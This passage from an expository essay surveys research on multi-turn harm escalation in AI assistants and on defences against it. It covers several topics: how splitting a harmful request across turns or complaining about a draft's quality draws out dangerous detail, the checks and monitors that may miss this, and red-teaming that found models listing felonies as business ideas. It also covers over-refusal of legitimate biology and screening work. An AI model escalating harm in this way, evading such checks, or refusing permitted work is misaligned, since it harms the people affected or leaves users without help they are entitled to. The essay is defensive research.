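In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) ran something like two of the four conditions. For 132 malicious aims, they compared asking for everything in one message with working towards it over a conversation. The rate of harmful results rose from 10% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.8% to 42% for Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 14% for GPT-5 mini. Four independent tries at Qwen's single-message rate would give only about 3%, so repeating the direct request could not produce this increase. But the simulated user asked for a new part of the project at each turn, and the researchers kept only aims that naturally divide into at least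 three stages, so the result shows the effect of splitting up a harmful task, which a user who only complains about quality doesn't do.

### Three ways to check a revision

While an assistant is in use, a developer can check each revision by judging the user's new message alone, the new answer as if someone had asked for it directly, or everything the assistant has disclosed so far.

| What the assistant sends | New turn alone | New answer | Everything so far |
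| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 2, in full | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Version 3, in full | Passes | Borderline or fails | Borderline or fails |
| Version 4, in full | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The contents of version 4, a paragraph at a time | Passes | Each paragraph may pass | Fails |

A check on the new turn is useless here, because the complaints contain nothing harmful.

For the second check, the developer gives a grader version 3 and a request that plainly describes it, such as one for an article that names the equipment thieves use. The grader doesn't see version 2, so it can't excuse version 3 as a small step. In the essay experiment, the judge that had not seen the drafts stayed closer to the human scores, which is some reason to leave them out. This check can fail when the assistant sends only its additions, as in the last row of the table.

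The third check combines the pieces. If *D*ₖ is everything disclosed by turn *k* and *A*ₖ is the new answer, then

*D*ₖ = *D*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *A*ₖ

The total can only grow, so once version 3 has gone out, a simple limit on the total would block even a new paragraph about insurance. The check should therefore block an answer only if the total is over the limit and the new answer adds to it. That rule would let through a tidier copy of version 3, which discloses nothing new, so the developer also needs the second check.

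Combining the second and third checks seems best for subjects where detail is dangerous, and both have to run before the user sees the answer. *THRD* (2026) proposes a system that checks both the history and the reply, but it checks each reply after sending it and uses the result at the next turn. Checking afterwards saves computation and may work against attacks that need many turns, but in the car-theft conversation it would flag version 4 only after the user had read it.

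#### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Many monitors look for a harmful purpose across a conversation, which is different from adding up what the assistant has disclosed. Mishra and colleagues built a monitor that combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original subject, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. In the car-theft conversation, the subject never changes and the assistant never refuses, so only the second signal could detect the problem, and only if the monitor treated operational detail as sensitive.

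They tested monitors on 972 conversations, each with three user turns. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Their own monitor scored 0.919, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, and Qwen3Guard, a small general-purpose safety model, scored 0.997. These scores may be too optimistic for quality-critique escalation, because the harmful conversations came from a set of deliberate attacks and the harmless ones from everyday chats, so a monitor could separate many of them by subject. It could not do that with the student and the thief, whose conversations share a subject.

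Guo and colleagues trained a monitor called TrajSafe, which reads the conversation before each reply and can instruct the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit the content, steer towards a related goal or refuse. They report that it reduced harm while keeping over-refusal low. Its training reward is

*R* = (1 − λ)(1 − *h*) + λ*s*

where *h* is the harm in the conversation, *s* rewards the monitor for not intervening too much, and λ is 0.5. If the user's goal is labelled harmless, *s* is 1 when the monitor stays silent. Otherwise it is 0.3 times the share of turns without an intervention.

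This reward works poorly when a student gets a harmful article by accident. Suppose the conversation has four turns and the student's goal is labelled harmless. If the monitor does not intervene and *h* is 0.8, it earns 0.60. If it intervenes once and removes all the harm, it earns 0.61. Intervening adds only 0.01 to the reward because the label describes the student's goal, not the article. A smaller λ would help, but it would also lead to more interventions in conversations that need none.

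Checking the whole conversation also requires keeping a record of it. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports that a conversation-level monitor for hateful picture stories had a high detection rate and very few false alarms, but notes that only providers with access to the full session can use one. A user who pastes version 2 into a new conversation would avoid the third check, although the second would still apply to the new answer.

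### Searching for ordinary requests that go wrong

These checks cover failures that a developer has already thought of. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find others. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Most automated versions search for a specific prompt, which real users are unlikely to type. *Abstractive red-teaming* instead searches for kinds of query, described in plain sentences such as "The query asks for a numbered list."

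The researchers started with 1.4 million first messages from public datasets and had a model describe each one's subject, tone and format. They used the descriptions to train one model that proposes categories and another that writes realistic queries for a category. They scored a category by sending 16 of its queries to the model under test, having a reward model rate how badly each answer broke a given principle, and averaging the ratings.

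They searched for high-scoring categories in two ways. One used reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other took the five worst answers so far, asked a model what the queries behind them had in common, wrote new queries with some of those features and repeated the process. Both methods found worse failures than random sampling in every setting tested. A filter gave the lowest score to queries that asked too openly for bad behaviour, so the remaining failures were ones an ordinary user might run into.

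One of these categories is about cars. Its queries asked Claude Opus 4.1 for exactly ten business ideas in the grey market, which is unofficial but legal. The answer had to be a list in a minimalist style, with short descriptions. The model often suggested serious crimes, including insurance fraud. One answer ended with a note that all its suggestions were felonies, so the model could identify the problem and still write the list.

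Most of that category describes the format. Asking for a fixed number of items might cause trouble because the model must keep filling the list after it runs out of legal ideas, but the published example includes no comparison without the formatting. Another category has better evidence. Rahn and colleagues report that questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. They suspect that training on separate datasets teaches models accidental links between format and content. If so, the phrase "more encyclopedic" could be linked to technical detail in a similar way.

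The search used only the first message of each conversation, so it could not have found quality-critique escalation. A developer could extend it by also training the two generators on later messages. The developer could then test categories such as "The user says an article about a crime lacks depth" and draw new training examples from any category that often led to harmful revisions. The seven models tested were also older than today's leading assistants, so the failures found in them may be gone even if the method still works.

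### What the extra caution costs

Since most complaints are innocent, any extra caution falls mainly on honest users.

Current models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older over-refusal tests, but they still refuse many legitimate biology requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. A third concerned ordinary human proteins, a third proteins from dangerous germs, and a third toxins or the most tightly controlled organisms. The wording was otherwise closely matched. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Even if the model with the highest rate refused everything in the two riskier groups, it must have refused at least 84% of the harmless requests.

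A model can refuse more requests without getting better at telling risky ones from harmless ones. The researchers measured roughly how much more often each model refused the riskiest requests than the harmless ones. This gap was largest for Grok 4.20, although six models refused more overall. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest requests. Nine of 18 models also gave hedged but real help with the riskiest requests, which a count of refusals would not show.

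Over-refusal can disable a safety check. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that, in a test of biosecurity screening, Claude Sonnet 5 declined to process 37 of 100 harmless items and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Opus 4.8 declined 18 and 71 respectively, while Haiku 4.5 processed everything. A developer who uses such a model to check revisions has to decide what to do when it refuses. Blocking the revision would add to over-refusal, but letting it through would leave the riskiest drafts unchecked.

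#### Reducing false refusals

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse in response to harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts from harmful training requests. A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before it was trained only on refusals, and all of them afterward. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to refuse whenever someone complained that an article on car theft was "too vague", the model might learn to refuse harmless requests containing that phrase.

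Their remedy is to train on the cleaned requests too, with helpful answers. Using 248 of these examples worked much better than using about 22,000 general ones. The model refused 1% of school maths problems instead of 96%, and 21% of a set of ordinary user questions instead of 57%. It was still more cautious than before safety training, when it refused 5% of those user questions. The model also became slightly less safe, with attack success rising from 1.4% to 8% on one benchmark and by 2 to 3 points on two others.

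*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) changed the answers in the safety examples instead of the requests. These answers usually begin with a stock refusal and then give a reason. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the reasons alone, it answered 71% of one set of harmless but alarming-looking requests, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than generic ones. Both studies used small models and a few hundred safety examples, so the gains may be smaller in an assistant whose developer has already worked on this problem.

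A developer can also inconvenience fewer honest users by running the checks only on subjects where detail is dangerous. Suppose 10 of 10,000 complaints would lead to a harmful revision, and a check catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Checking every complaint stops 9 harmful revisions and flags about 100 harmless ones. If only 200 of the complaints concern dangerous subjects, and these include all 10 harmful cases, checking only those 200 still stops 9 and wrongly flags about 2. The false alarm rate would probably be higher on these subjects, because harmless and harmful articles look more alike, but even at 10% there would be only 19 false alarms.

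When a revision is flagged, the assistant can respond with the harmless expansion described earlier instead of refusing. A student whose request was flagged by mistake will then still get a longer article.
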